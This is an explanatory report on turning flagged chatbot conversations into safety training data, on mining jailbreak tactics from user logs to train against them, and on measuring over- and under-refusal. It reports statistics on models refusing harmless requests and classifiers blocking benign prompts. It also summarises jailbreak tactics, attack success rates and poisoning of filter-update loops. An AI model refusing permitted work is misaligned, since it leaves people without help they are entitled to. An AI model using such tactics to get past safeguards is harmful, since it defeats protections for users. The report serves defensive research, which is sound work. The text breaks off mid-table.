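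The wording of a corrected reply matters as well as its content. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and classified how they refused. Most models justified their refusals on ethical grounds, which puts the blame on the user, instead of citing their own rules or limits. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper found that users dislike short, unexplained refusals more than ones that explain or redirect. If a team copies corrected replies from an existing model, it will probably copy the moralising too. The reply to the man looking for his former partner can decline without calling him a stalker, and a reproachful reply to Tomas might stop him from saying anything more.

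### A flat refusal or a partial answer

For a long time, developers trained models to comply or refuse based on the user's apparent intent. Yuan and colleagues show the weakness of this approach with two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting a firework composition from a distance. OpenAI's o3 fully answered the prompt that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that was worded slightly more suspiciously.

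Their alternative, safe-completion training, judges the reply instead. In the supervised stage, the model learns to choose between a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that suggests something else. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes replies and training favours those with a high reward:

r = h × s

Here, s is the safety score, from 0 (a severe violation of the policy) to 1 (full compliance), and h is the helpfulness score, also from 0 to 1. A reply can get a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative.

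Suppose a full answer to the firework question scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, a flat refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general answer about safety standards scores 0.6 and 1. Multiplying the scores gives rewards of 0.09, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the general answer. But a very helpful answer with a minor violation, scoring 1 and 0.7, would get a reward of 0.7 and beat the general answer, which has no violation. A strict policy therefore needs safety scores that fall steeply even for small violations.

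OpenAI also had to rewrite its policy on wrongdoing so that it depends on whether the reply would make a crime materially easier, rather than whether the user is seeking advice on one. A model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves work. It should still refuse if the user states a clear intention to cause harm, even when the information is general enough to be allowed otherwise.

Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training and tested them on about 9,000 anonymised ChatGPT prompts on safety topics. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intention is unclear, and about as safe on benign and malicious ones. On malicious prompts, its safe replies scored more than a point higher for helpfulness than the other model's, on a scale from 1 to 4.

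Part of this last gain comes from the scoring rules. A flat refusal gets a 1 by definition, general safety advice gets a 2, and concrete alternatives get a 3, so a model that has learned to add alternatives is bound to score better. The human evaluation is stronger evidence. Reviewers compared replies to 2,000 prompts about wrongdoing without seeing OpenAI's policy:

| | Refusal training | Safe-completion training |
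|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: replies rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled pair: judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: replies rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

The second pair also differs in architecture, training data and general ability, so the controlled pair is the better test of the method. In that pair, the safe-completion model did slightly worse on malicious requests about wrongdoing, although its unsafe replies tended to be less harmful. On prompts about dangerous biology, a model grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

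For three of the four invented cases, the choice is fairly easy. The landlady should get everything she asked for. No useful part of a search for the former partner is safe to provide, so the model should decline and redirect. Tomas needs a response that addresses his situation, which neither a bare refusal nor a milder diet plan would do.

### Look-alikes, duplicates and the mixture

A model trained only on harmful requests tends to refuse too much, so each example that teaches the model to refuse needs a harmless counterpart. For the man's request, this could be a woman asking how to remove her own address from people-search sites. The landlady's request needs a harmful counterpart, such as a request for a threatening letter. If a footballer of Tomas's age who eats normally asks what to have before a match, the model should give an ordinary answer.

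For GPT-4, OpenAI had models rewrite disallowed requests into "boundary prompts" that were as similar as possible but harmless, then rewarded GPT-4 for answering them. *Poly-Guard* (2025) uses a similar method to stress-test moderation models, with instructions to change as few words as possible and keep the sensitive subject. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), some pairs of prompts are about the same event or institution, but one prompt asks for an explanation and the other for propaganda. Adding pairs like these sharply reduced false refusals, and the model still refused most harmful requests. An extra verification step brought no significant further improvement.

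Next, the team removes duplicates. Suppose 400 of 1,000 flagged conversations come from one person who kept rewording the same request. That person would supply 40% of the examples without a limit, but only 3 of 603, or 0.5%, with a limit of three. Reflection set this limit for identical WildChat prompts because WildChat contains so many templates. To catch reworded attempts, a team also needs to compare meanings and group conversations by account.

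The safety examples then join a much larger training set. For the model that Reflection trained to teach Beam its behaviour, they made up 1.62% of the supervised examples but, because they were short, 0.18% of the tokens. If training gives every token equal weight, the token share is the better measure of their influence. Reflection also trained for safety with reinforcement learning, so these shares do not show how much safety data is enough on its own.

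Even a small supervised share can matter, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows. Reflection models this as

dL/dt ≈ 2κηgπ(1 − π)

where π is the share of replies that show the behaviour, L is its log-odds (the logarithm of π/(1 − π)), g is its advantage in reward over the alternatives, and κη is a constant for the training set-up. With the same advantage, a behaviour that appears in 10% of replies gains log-odds about nine times as fast as one that appears in 1%. A few hundred good examples of asking a distressed teenager about food could give the later stage something to build on.

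### Three kinds of data from one flag

The pipeline so far produces a supervised example, which consists of a conversation prefix and a corrected reply. Training minimises

−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prefix and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the corrected reply. The sum should cover only those tokens. If it also covers the model's earlier turns in the log, the new model learns to imitate them, including any faults.

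A preference pair also uses the faulty reply, labelled as the worse of two. Developers can use many such pairs to train a reward model, which scores replies during reinforcement learning, or train the chatbot on the pairs directly. Direct preference optimisation, a common method of the second kind, minimises

−log σ(β[log(p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x)) − log(p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x))])

where y⁺ is the corrected reply, y⁻ the faulty one, p the model in training, p₀ the model before this training, β a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The model improves its score by making the corrected reply more likely relative to the faulty one than it was at the start.

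Logged mistakes are particularly useful in such pairs. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of reward models, compared wrong answers that models gave naturally with answers in which they were told to insert subtle errors. The natural errors were harder for reward models to detect. A false date that a chatbot gave to a real student may therefore be more useful for training than an invented one. The two replies in a pair should be similar in length and style, or the model may learn that longer replies are better.

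Classifier data needs only a text and a label, not a corrected reply. Tomas's messages become a positive example for a classifier that detects signs of disordered eating. The landlady's letter is a harmless example for a classifier that detects threatening requests, but a positive one for a classifier that detects over-refusals. The bridge question is of little use for training a harm classifier. One flagged conversation can supply all three kinds of data, so a team should record each use to keep training and test conversations separate.

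### What companies have disclosed

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 is still unusually specific about how the company built its safety training data. Most of the prompts came from production traffic, with users' consent. Moderation models, GPT-4 and human reviewers sorted them by type of content, and the company added prompts from red-teamers, models and other datasets. GPT-4 then graded replies against written rules, for instance as a refusal in the desired style or an evasive refusal, and the grades became part of the reward. An early version of GPT-4 had refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes, while the later version warned about smoking and suggested places to buy them.

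To reduce factual errors, OpenAI collected ChatGPT replies that users had flagged as untrue, had people label comparisons, and used those comparisons to train reward models. It used the flags only to select cases. GPT-4 complied with requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, and its accuracy on a test of common misconceptions was about 60%, up from 30% for an earlier version. Neither figure measures how much the production data contributed.

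In October 2025, OpenAI reported results from its work on how its models respond to users in distress. Staff wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, had clinicians review them, trained the model, and measured it again. OpenAI compared the new GPT-5 with the August version on difficult tests and in estimates from traffic, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o.

| Topic | Acceptable replies on hard tests | Fewer bad replies, rated by clinicians | Fewer bad replies in production traffic |
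|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 27% → 92% | 39% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% → 91% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 97% | 42% | About 80% |

On the hard tests for psychosis and mania, bad replies fell by 89%, much more than in actual traffic. Part of the gap is expected, because the hard tests favour cases that older models handled badly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also reports that accuracy on short factual questions fell slightly, from 46% to 44%, as did the score for extremism, from 93.3% to 92.5%. These declines could be noise, but they show why a team should retest topics it did not mean to change. OpenAI does not report how many training examples came from real conversations.

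In their 2026 disclosures, companies confirm that they train on user conversations but give little detail about how. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists chats and coding sessions from users who gave permission or who submitted feedback or bug reports, including through the thumbs buttons. It says the training data may also include data from employees' use of internal models. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) gives the same sources for Claude Haiku 5.5. According to ConductAtlas, a site that summarises companies' policies, Anthropic's privacy policy also allows training on conversations flagged for safety review, even if the user has opted out.

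OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card describes production conversations as a source of difficult tests, but its short statement on training data doesn't mention flagged conversations. In a card for an August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI adds that safety classifiers help keep harmful and sensitive material out of the training data. Filtering all data this way would remove the conversations needed for safety training, so those conversations presumably need a separate route into the training data.

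A developer may be able to fix a problem by changing the system prompt before retraining the model. In its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports that some replies about suicide and self-harm had become worse. It largely solved the problem by changing the system prompt on Claude.ai and planned to address it in training for later models.

### How it goes wrong

A model may learn to refuse requests because they contain a certain word. After training on the man's request, it might refuse anyone who asks for an address, including a patient looking for a new dentist. Refusals would then rise on similar but harmless requests that were not in the training data. A test of harmful requests alone would miss this and might show an improvement. Anthropic tests election questions with 300 harmful requests and 300 legitimate ones, based on patterns in real use. Claude Haiku 5.5 responded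 safely to all the harmful ones and refused 0.33% of the legitimate ones.

The test also has to recognise a good partial answer. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) measures refusals by searching the first 400 characters of each reply for typical refusal phrases, and notes that this does not measure safety. Such a detector would count a safe, general answer to a dangerous question as a failure to refuse. The study also repeats its training with five random seeds, which helps separate a real change from chance.

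A more basic mistake is to train on the faulty reply. This can happen if an export script includes the whole conversation or someone swaps the labels in a preference pair. In Tomas's case, the new model might start to praise other teenagers for skipping meals. Engineers can check for this mistake by measuring how likely the model is to write the logged faulty replies before and after training. If that probability rises across many cases, the data probably contains the wrong targets.

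One persistent user can still dominate the data if the search for duplicates misses reworded attempts. The model then handles that person's phrasing better but barely improves on similar requests from others. The team can count examples per account, then retrain without the largest contributor's examples to see whether the result changes.

Tests drawn from the same flags as the training data make all of these problems harder to see. If a team randomly assigns 20% of conversations to the test set, a user with five near-identical attempts has a 67% chance of appearing in both sets. The team should therefore assign whole accounts and groups of similar conversations to a single set. Even then, both sets contain only conversations that the original classifier flagged. A model that does well on these tests but much worse on user reports or a random sample of traffic has probably learned to avoid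 only the versions of the failure that the classifier detects. OpenAI guards against a similar problem in its jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra, where half the prompts come from an attacking model that it did not use to generate training data.

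## Collecting jailbreak tactics from user logs to train against them

A corrected reply deals with one request, but users can reuse a jailbreak tactic with any request. Researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and two other universities therefore separated the tactics in public chat logs from the requests those tactics disguised, then combined the tactics with new requests to make training data. They describe this method, WildTeaming, in *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024).

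### From chat logs to a list of tactics

The researchers began with single-turn conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat in which OpenAI's moderation service had flagged the user's message or the reply. They included flagged replies because the service sometimes misses subtle harmful prompts.

Many flagged prompts are undisguised requests. To remove these, the researchers gave every prompt to Tulu 2 7B, a small model with light safety training. They kept the roughly 16,850 prompts that produced answers Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard, labeled harmful.

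The researchers read about 200 of these and defined 35 tactics. GPT-4 then went through all the prompts. For each one, it restated the underlying request in plain words, identified tactics from the list and proposed new ones. It also had to quote the passage that used each tactic and explain why the tactic applied.

Mining the user logs produced 105,438 mentions of tactics, often with different names for the same idea. Software compared the definitions and grouped similar ones, which left 5,688 clusters. That number depends on how similar definitions had to be to be grouped together. Some tactics concern format or genre. Others add a disclaimer, present the harm as a joke or blame the model in advance for refusing.

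The researchers also had GPT-4 count the tactics in prompts from other sources:

| Source | Prompts | Tactics per prompt | Distinct tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat users | 8,981 | 6.93 | 3,903 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M users | 7,873 | 5.49 | 2,526 |
| Both groups of users | 16,854 | 6.26 | 5,688 |
| DAN, a collection of jailbreak templates | 666 | 6.57 | 510 |
| PAIR, an automated attack method | 400 | 4.64 | 162 |
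| Safe-RLHF, a safety training set | 500 | 2.07 | 84 |
| Safety-Tuned Llamas, a safety training set | 500 | 1.82 | 66 |
| HH-RLHF, a safety training set | 500 | 1.77 | 66 |

The user prompts contained about six tactics each, compared with about two in the older training sets. This gap exaggerates how elaborate users' harmful prompts usually are, because the researchers kept only user prompts that succeeded in jailbreaking a model. But it does suggest that the older sets contained few complex jailbreaks. The counts of distinct tactics are harder to compare, since a larger sample will contain more of them.

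### Writing new attacks

A language model creates each disguised prompt by rewriting a plain harmful request using randomly selected tactics. Two classifiers then discard rewrites that are off topic or no longer harmful. In a test against the open model Vicuna-7B, this filtering reduced the average number of attempts needed for a successful jailbreak from 3.64 to 2.46.

Developers need to find many different weaknesses, so the researchers also measured variety:

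S = (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅) / 5

Here Aᵢ is the share of harmful requests for which a method finds i clearly different successful attacks within 30 attempts. A method that always finds one attack but never a second scores 20%. AutoDAN, an earlier method, scored 19–20% on all four open models tested.

Against GPT-4, WildTeaming scored 60% on this measure and PAIR scored 45%. When one successful attack was enough, they scored 80% and 79%. Users' tactics therefore helped mainly by making the attacks more varied.

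### Four kinds of training prompt

The researchers used WildTeaming to build WildJailbreak, a public dataset of about 262,000 prompts with target replies. It has four types of prompt, which the table illustrates with invented examples.

| Type | Pairs | Example | Target reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, harmful | 50,050 | A man asks for the new address of a former partner who has blocked him. | Refusal |
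| Direct, benign | 50,050 | A woman asks how to remove her own address from people-search sites. | Answer |
| Disguised, harmful | 82,728 | The man hides his request in an elaborate story. | Refusal |
| Disguised, benign | 78,706 | A novelist uses an equally elaborate story to ask why people-search sites exist. | Answer |

The direct benign prompts serve the same purpose as OpenAI's boundary prompts for GPT-4. Training on the disguised harmful prompts teaches the model to recognise a harmful request hidden by a jailbreak tactic, and training on the disguised benign ones keeps it from treating every story or unusual format as an attack.

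GPT-4 wrote the direct prompts, and the harmful ones cover 13 risk categories. GPT-3.5 wrote the replies. Each disguised harmful prompt has the same target refusal as its direct version. Only the tactics come from user logs. This is useful because most flagged messages in WildChat are sexual, and the method can apply a tactic from a sexual role-play to a request about fraud or weapons.

### What each kind contributes

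To test the dataset, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B on about 300,000 general examples with refusals removed. They then added 50,000 pairs from each WildJailbreak type or from only some types. The first two columns of results come from 2,000 disguised harmful prompts and 250 disguised benign ones held out of training.

| WildJailbreak data added | Disguised harmful: attack succeeds | Disguised benign: model refuses | Direct harmful (HarmBench): attack succeeds | DAN templates: attack succeeds |
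|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 0.8% | 59.1% | 66.0% |
| All four types | 1.7% | 1.6% | 3.1% | 14.0% |
| Harmful only | 0.2% | 54.4% | 5.7% | 36.7% |
| Direct only | 57.5% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 43.7% |
| Disguised only | 2.5% | 2.8% | 20.8% | 16.0% |

The 71.0% starting point is somewhat artificial, because disguised attacks succeeded 60.4% of the time when the original general data kept its refusals. The full mixture's 1.6% refusal rate is imprecise because it represents four of 250 prompts.

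Training on direct prompts alone gave little protection against disguised ones, and training on disguised prompts alone left the model weaker against direct ones. The model trained only on harmful prompts blocked almost every disguised attack but refused more than half of the disguised benign prompts. This over-refusal barely showed on XSTest, a set of harmless plain prompts that sound dangerous, where the model refused 10.0%, compared with 8.8% for the model trained on the full mixture.

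The benign examples also seem to have improved the defence itself. DAN templates succeeded against the harmful-only model 36.7% of the time, compared with 14.0% for the model trained on all four types. The harmful-only model may have learned to refuse anything in WildJailbreak's style, which would not help against jailbreaks written in a different style.

Training on even 2,000 safety examples helped considerably, but it took up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 general ones, for the model to respond appropriately to more than 95% of prompts. Adding the full WildJailbreak mixture did little harm to general ability. The model's score rose by 7.7% on one chat benchmark and fell by 1.7% on another.

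*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a similar problem in a newer model. The team used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on WildJailbreak's harmful prompts. When the reward depended only on safety, the model refused 95–97% of the test prompts. Only 2,000 of the 2,210 test prompts were harmful, so it must have refused about half or more of the harmless ones.

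The Qwen team fixed this by changing the reward. Unsafe replies scored −10 or lower, refusals scored −5 or lower, and all other replies received a helpfulness score. Refusals fell to 5–6%, so the model usually answered harmful prompts without refusing. One classifier rated 97–98% of its replies safe, but a second judge rated only 83–87% safe. A penalty for refusing can thus partly replace benign examples, though the measured safety of the resulting answers depends heavily on the judge.

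### Updating a filter from a few examples

Retraining a large chatbot is slow and expensive. A company can respond to a new attack faster by updating a separate filter that checks messages before the chatbot answers them. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works when the company has seen only a few examples of the attack.

First, a language model summarises the strategy behind an observed jailbreak and imitates it for a different harmful request. It writes 1,000 imitations per strategy, covering many kinds of harm. The team then trains the filter on the observed jailbreaks, the imitations and harmless WildChat queries, and adjusts the threshold to keep the filter's original refusal rate.

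The researchers tried six attack strategies on three chatbots, with one observed example per strategy. The updated filter cut the attacks' success rate by 99.6% for the same strategies and by 93.6% for variants it had not seen, such as the same attack in a different code. Much of this reduction came from the imitations. Across both groups of attacks, the average success rate was 12% when the team repeated the observed examples and about 1.3% when it used 1,000 imitation attempts. Filters based on text patterns stopped most attacks like the examples but did much worse on the variants.

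Peng and colleagues generated the attacks with published tools instead of finding them in logs. Their results show how well a filter can adapt once a company has an example of an attack, but the company must first notice the attack. They also point out that rapid response may be inadequate where a single harmful answer could cause great damage. The harmless queries for both training and testing came from WildChat, so the rate of false alarms could be higher on other traffic.

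Anthropic included rapid response in its 2025 plan for protecting models against serious misuse. When it announced those safeguards, Anthropic said it expected people to discover new jailbreaks and that it would need to keep improving its defences.

This kind of loop learns from text that attackers wrote, so attackers can try to corrupt it. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, found that planted examples making up about 1% of the training data could make a filter block harmless messages on a chosen subject or let jailbreaks through.

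They tested two defences. The first used a model to screen jailbreaks before the expansion step. It missed about 10% of the planted examples and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. The second used a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in the text it processes to write the imitations. In the one attack they tried against it, it cut false alarms on the targeted subject from 98% to 0%. But they used only fixed attacks, and they expect attackers who adapt to the defence to do better.

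A company should also compare the old and new filters on ordinary traffic, topic by topic. If a topic makes up one in 10,000 conversations, blocking every conversation on that topic would raise the overall false-positive rate by only 0.01 percentage points.

### How well old tactics prepare a model for new ones

The tests on WildJailbreak's own prompts mostly measure defence against familiar tactics, because the same procedure produced the training and test prompts. The drop from 66.0% to 14.0% on DAN templates is better evidence that the training carries over to other jailbreaks. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports a related test of a detector trained on WildGuardMix, another dataset that draws on WildChat. The detector's performance fell only modestly on 412 WildJailbreak prompts, chosen because they shared little wording with the training data and used tactics absent from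 it.

Tactics also change over time. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) collects 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own predictions reduced the overall miss rate from about 4% to 0.3%, with false alarms on 0.1% of harmless queries, and worked at least as well as retraining it on correct labels.

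This result probably overstates how well the method works. The researchers drew about 3,000 of the jailbreaks from 76 templates on one website, sampling the templates by popularity, so the same wording recurred often. A detector that fails to recognise a new tactic, however, would label it harmless and learn from that wrong label.

Piet and colleagues therefore built a second system to look for new tactics. When a chatbot gives a harmful reply, the system separates the user's jailbreak wording from the request and tries that wording with ten other harmful requests. If the new replies cover at least five kinds of harm, the system reports a jailbreak. It missed more of the known jailbreaks than the retrained detector but found some unfamiliar ones that the detector missed. A company could have people review these finds before using them to update a filter.

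Ordinary users may not invent new jailbreak tactics very quickly. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) examined a sample from 2.2 million public conversations and found that jailbreaks were about as complex as ordinary chat. The complexity of users' messages in WildChat also stayed stable over time. But the researchers counted any exchange with a toxic user message as a jailbreak attempt, even a blunt insult, and their measures, such as length and variety of vocabulary, cannot show whether a tactic is new. The study is therefore weak evidence about skilled attackers.

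Developers do not rely on this kind of training alone. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes training against known attacks as the basic defence but "not a silver bullet". Cunningham and colleagues note that attackers usually find ways around defences that once worked.

The best evidence on recent models comes from *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained four open models against attacks based on WildJailbreak's requests. In each round, three automated systems attack the current model, and an AI research agent then helps choose and refine ways of training on the successful attacks. The method keeps the version with the largest safety gain, provided it still follows instructions and answers harmless requests about as well as the original model.

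The researchers then tested the models with X-Teaming, an attack they had not used in training. It adapts to the model's replies over up to seven turns and can try up to ten plans.

| Model | WildJailbreak attacks succeed: before → after | X-Teaming attacks succeed: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.1% → 0.5% | 80.5% → 17.0% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 85.2% → 2.6% | 100% → 27.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.2% → 0.7% | 98.7% → 37.7% |
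| Safin-1 | 2.1% → 0.4% | 64.8% → 43.4% |

WildJailbreak's tactics date from 2024 or earlier, but they still worked on most test prompts for Ministral and about a third for DeepSeek, so old tactics remain worth training against. The training also helped against a new kind of attack, lowering X-Teaming's average success rate from 86% to 31%. The same attack succeeded 57–85% of the time against GPT-5.6-Luna, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which had not had this training.

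But a good score on old tactics is weak evidence of how a model will handle new ones. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded least often against Safin-1 both before and after training, but X-Teaming attacks succeeded most often against it after training. The figures may also understate the remaining risk, because the judge counted an attack as successful only if the reply fully complied with the harmful request. Each X-Teaming result comes from a single run on 159 harmful requests, so small differences between models could be noise. The researchers also tested H-CoT, another unfamiliar attack, but they had used some of its prompts to choose between model versions, so the X-Teaming results are better evidence of how the models handle new tactics.

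The training lowered Ministral's accuracy on a test of difficult science questions from 71% to 66%, and both Ministral and Safin-1 fully answered slightly fewer harmless requests afterward. The other three models did as well as before or better on the science test.

X-Teaming's remaining successes also suggest that teams should look for new training data in longer conversations. WildTeaming collected tactics only from single-turn conversations, so it could not capture how users gradually overcome a model's refusals over many messages. A company that mines its own logs should include these longer conversations and record how the user responds to each refusal.

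## Measuring how often a model refuses too much or too little

A company can estimate how often its model over-refuses and under-refuses by labelling a random sample of its traffic. Under-refusal is much harder to measure this way because so few of the sampled requests are harmful.

### Two error rates

The team first decides whether to count replies, conversations or users. If a sample is one conversation with ten replies and the model wrongly refuses once, the error rate is 10% by replies and 100% by conversations. Counting replies suits comparisons between models, while counting conversations or users shows how many people encountered the problem.

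Reviewers then label each request against the policy before they see the reply, since a refusal may make an innocent request look suspicious. They label the reply separately. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, sort exchanges into four groups in this way. BR and BC are the benign requests that the model refused and complied with, and HR and HC are the same for requests it should refuse. The two error rates have different denominators:

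over-refusal rate = BR / (BR + BC)

under-refusal rate = HC / (HR + HC)

Many published figures give only the share of all requests that a model refused, which can hide a large difference between models. In the invented example below, each model receives the same 100,000 requests, and its policy says to decline 500 of them.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 450 of 500 | 250 of 500 |
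| Benign requests refused | 995 of 99,500 | 1,195 of 99,500 |
| Share of all requests refused | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Over-refusal rate | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Under-refusal rate | 10% | 50% |

### What counts as a refusal

A reply may begin by refusing and then help anyway, or begin by agreeing and then deliver something else. Li and colleagues therefore label each reply as full, partial or no compliance based on what it delivers. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, uses a similar rule for borderline cases. A reply counts as compliance if it does the requested task with a different framing, but as refusal if it does a different task, such as giving marketing tips to a user who asked for a fake review.

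Models sometimes decline requests for reasons unrelated to safety. Joad and colleagues include cases where the request is too vague to answer or needs an ability the model lacks. A chatbot without web access is right to say that it can't open a link, so counting this reply as over-refusal would lead a team to try to fix correct behaviour.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* adds two labels for responses. A "pivot" helps with a different goal, such as by giving safety advice, and a "clarification" only asks the user a question. Reflection counts a pivot as correct for a harmful request and as an error for a harmless one. It counts any attempt to answer a harmful request as an error, even if the model leaves out the dangerous details. Many of the partial answers that OpenAI's safe-completion training encourages would count as errors under this rule, so under-refusal rates from the two companies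 are not comparable.

### Judges and keyword matching

The cheapest way to find refusals is to search for phrases such as "I can't help with that". Jordan compared this method with two LLM judges on 7,664 prompts from public benchmarks. The judges came from companies other than the one that made the tested model, and a reply counted as a refusal only if both classified it as one.

| Model | Refusals by keyword | Refusals by both judges |
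|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 32.8% | 20.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.0% | 11.5% |

GPT-5 mini often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered, while Opus 5 tended to refuse in conversational language that the keyword search missed. GPT-5 mini refused almost five times as often as Opus 5 according to the keyword search, but less than twice as often according to the judges' labels. Because the search overcounted refusals for GPT-5 mini and undercounted them for Opus 5, no single correction would fix the counts for both models.

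Soft refusals are hard for judges to classify too. Jordan labelled 100 replies by hand, choosing mostly difficult ones. The judges agreed with each other on 89 of them, and Jordan agreed with the judges on 91% of those 89. In seven of the eight disagreements, the judges labelled the reply a refusal and Jordan labelled it compliance. *RAW*, the study of how users react to refusals, compares two judges that agreed on 89% of the same replies overall. But among risky prompts to GPT-4o mini in one sample, one judge counted 978 refusals and the other 339. A team that changes its judge should therefore relabel the old replies with the new judge before reporting a trend.

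Keyword matching is still useful for sorting a large log into likely and unlikely refusals, as long as people or judges then label a sample from both groups.

### Refusals that the model did not write

A request can fail at three points. A classifier may stop it before or while the model answers, the model may write a refusal, or a filter may remove the finished answer. Jordan distinguished these cases using the stop reasons and error codes that the providers return with each reply.

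The difference was largest for Claude Opus 5. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,319 harmless prompts that look harmful, Anthropic's classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts and the model wrote refusals to another 6.2%, so the classifier caused almost three-quarters of the 23.6% total. Opus 5 had the lowest rate of written refusals among the six models tested, but the third-highest rate when blocks were included. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote refusals to 32.8% of the same prompts, and Jordan recorded no classifier blocks for it.

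The problems behind these numbers need different fixes. Better training examples could make Haiku 4.5 answer more of the prompts, but they wouldn't affect requests that a classifier blocks before Opus 5 can respond. Reducing those blocks requires retraining the classifier or changing its threshold. A company that stores only the text of replies can't tell a model's refusal from a classifier's block, and blocked requests may be missing from its data entirely because they have no reply text.

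Excluding refusals can badly distort a result. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested whether models could recognise genetic sequences that encode toxins. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to engage with 76.4% of the toxin sequences and 6.6% of the benign ones. Excluding these refusals, rather than counting them as warnings, changed the measured detection rate by a factor of about ten. A report should give both results, because a refusal doesn't prove that the model recognised the toxin and neither choice is obviously right.

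Some products now pass a blocked request to another model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how this complicated independent tests of Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards hand some requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis included the substitute answers in its scores. Vals AI published one set of scores that included them and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. On that test, the switch to Opus 4.8 appeared in a separate log event but not in the response, so a reviewer who read only the responses would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

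### How certain a rate is

For a rate p measured on n independent items, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

and the 95% interval is roughly the rate plus or minus two standard errors. This works well for common events. A refusal rate of 2.3% in 100,000 prompts has an interval of about 2.2% to 2.4%.

It fails when the sample contains no events, because the formula then gives an error of zero. The team can instead ask how high the true rate could be while still leaving a 5% chance of seeing nothing in N trials. Solving (1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05 gives

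p ≈ 3 / N

Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, had no failures on 300 harmful election requests, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1% on such requests if each one counts as an independent trial.

For under-refusal, N is the number of harmful requests in the sample, not the sample size. If 0.04% of conversations contain a request the model should decline, a random sample of 100,000 contains about 40 of them. A model that declined all 40 could still fail on about 7% of such requests, so companies also need difficult test sets.

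The formulas also assume that the items are independent, which they aren't if one user sent many of them. The team can handle this by resampling whole users instead of single conversations when it calculates the interval. For similar reasons, testing more prompts is more informative than collecting many replies to each of a few prompts. In one of Jordan's experiments with Opus 5, going from one reply per prompt to ten narrowed the interval by a third, while going from 10 prompts to 60 more than halved it.

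### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge's sensitivity is another name for its recall, and its specificity is 1 minus its false-positive rate. The rate that the judge reports is a mixture of true cases it caught and false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

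Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity labels 2.0% of replies as wrong refusals. The corrected rate is 0.01 / 0.89, or about 1.1%. Nearly half of the judge's positive labels are false alarms, even though it labels 99% of acceptable replies correctly.

If the team measured the 99% specificity by checking 600 acceptable replies and finding six errors, the true specificity could be from about 97.8% to 99.5%. At 99.5%, the corrected rate would be 1.7%. At 98% it would be zero, and below that the formula gives a negative number, so the team can't distinguish the true rate from zero. To narrow this range, the team should mostly check ordinary replies.

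A single agreement figure is not enough for the correction, because it doesn't show how many of the judge's errors were false alarms. Reflection's judge matched the majority of three human annotators on 91.5% of 600 replies, and the judge used by Li and colleagues matched human labels on 95% of 100, but both figures have this limitation. Both teams also checked their judges on prompts from safety tests, where refusals are much more common than in ordinary traffic.

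### Sampling more where the bad cases are

Labeling a random sample wastes most of the labels on conversations with no problem. A team can use stratified sampling instead, which means dividing traffic into groups with a classifier, sampling at random within each group, and weighting each group's result by its share of traffic.

Suppose the classifier gives 1% of traffic a high score. Reviewers label 500 conversations from this group and find 100 bad ones. They label 2,000 from the remaining 99% and find one.

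| Group | Share of traffic | Bad in sample | Contribution to total | Standard error of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
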